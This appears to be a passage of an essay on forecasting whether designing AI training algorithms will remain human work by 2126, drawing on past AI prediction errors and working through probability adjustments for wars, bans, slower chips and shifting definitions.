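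Tetlock and colleagues chose borders and nuclear weapons because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance. AI has changed much faster. The 1997 group also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years. Unless that happens sooner, nobody can finish scoring those estimates until 2097.

### AI forecasts have missed in both directions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was wrong by decades. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Regardless of when people made their predictions, they most often put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and the predictions current in 2012 resembled those that had already failed.

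The survey of AI researchers put high-level machine intelligence at 2061 when it was run in 2016, and at 2047 when it was run in 2023. The forecast therefore went from 45 years away to 24. The later figure falls within the suspicious range of about twenty years, but a habit of always answering "twenty years" doesn't explain why the date moved closer.

Forecasts that underestimated AI progress are just as easy to find. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score an AI system would reach by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the best system reached about 50%. In a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, superforecasters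 gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

These recent failures mostly involve tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest, so they don't prove that forecasts for open-ended research are also too cautious. A poll on work much closer to algorithm design probably erred the other way. In 2015, the data science website KDnuggets asked readers when machines would do most expert-level data science tasks. Of 255 voters, 51% chose ten years or less and 18.8% chose never, according to KDnuggets' *Data Scientists Automated and Unemployed by 2025?*. By 2025, agents could write much of the code but still needed a lot of checking, so the majority's forecast seems to have been too early. The voters were site visitors who chose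 to respond, and the poll didn't define "expert-level".

Forecasts can also move back and forth. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks that appeared in surveys from both 2016 and the 2020s, and found that respondents had moved the dates later for 15 tasks and earlier for 3. Then, between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved 21 of 32 dates earlier. Formal models disagree too. In one group of them, the date by which human-level or similarly powerful AI had a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2052 to after 3000.

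A record like this is a reason to distrust confident answers about 2126 on either side. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 5% chance that machines will still need people, but the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is wrong. If Laplace's 42% is the best guess in that case, the combined estimate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 42%, or 16%. The same doubt would lower an initial estimate of 95% to 79%.

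### Wars, bans and slower chips

A temporary halt in AI research affects the forecast much less than a permanent one. If the chance that machines take over algorithm design is 3% a year, a war that halts all AI research for ten years removes ten of the hundred years in which that could happen. This raises the probability that the skill is still human in 2126 from 5% to 6%. If there is instead a 0.5% risk each year that research stops for good, the probability rises to about 16%.

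Grace and colleagues ruled out major disruptions to science only for high-level machine intelligence, so anyone who uses that forecast has to add the risk separately. If there is a 10% chance of a stop that comes before automation and lasts past 2126, the chance that automation has not happened by then rises from roughly 20% on the survey's curve to 28%. People who forecast full automation of labour may already have included such risks, so adding them could count them twice.

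If the chip industry were destroyed, machines could not design training algorithms, but people might also have no reason to design them. After a few decades, the people who knew how would be dead, so it would be odd to say that the skill had remained human for the whole century.

A ban works differently because its effect depends almost entirely on when it starts. If governments ban a design system that already works, they stop only its use, and people are no longer the only ones who can do the work. An effective ban on the research would have to start before such a system exists. For example, if the annual chance of automation is 3% for ten years and a ban then cuts it to 0.3% for ninety years, the chance of no automation over the century is 56%. Voluntary accords like those of 2026 are too weak to justify assuming such a large cut.

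If chips stop improving, the hazard rate would probably fall gradually. Twenty years at 3% a year followed by eighty at 0.5% would leave a 36% chance that designing algorithms is still a human skill after a century. In Davidson's version that counts growth in computing power as trials, the trials would stop once companies could neither buy better chips nor afford larger training runs. That is probably too strict, since people and agents could still look for better algorithms on the computers they had.

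### If the words change

In 1926, a "computer" was a person whose job was to do calculations. A prediction that computing would still be skilled human work in 2026 would have been wrong if "computing" meant doing calculations, but right if it included programming, which now employs millions of people. The meaning of "machine learning" could change just as much. For instance, if future systems rewrite their own weights as they work, there may be no separate training algorithm for anyone to design.

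In a comment on the KDnuggets poll, computer scientist Katharina Morik wrote that machines take over more and more subtasks, but that the expert level is always just above what they can do. By that definition, the claim stays true forever, the hazard rate is zero, and the forecast contains no information about machines. KDnuggets' founder, Gregory Piatetsky, suggested instead fixing the standard to what data scientists with a doctorate or equivalent skill were doing at the time.

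A forecaster could list what engineers do in 2026 when they choose an objective, architecture, update rule, data and settings for a new problem, and ask whether machines will do all of that alone by 2126. But a fixed list would miss new, higher-level design work that people may take up later.

A forecaster can also treat the question no longer applying as a separate outcome. Suppose the chances for 2126 are 15% that the work still needs people, 65% that machines do it alone, and 20% that nothing recognisable as the work exists. The chance that it remains a human skill is then 15% if the third outcome counts as a failure, 19% (15/80) if it is excluded, and 35% if it counts as a success because no machine ever took over the work.
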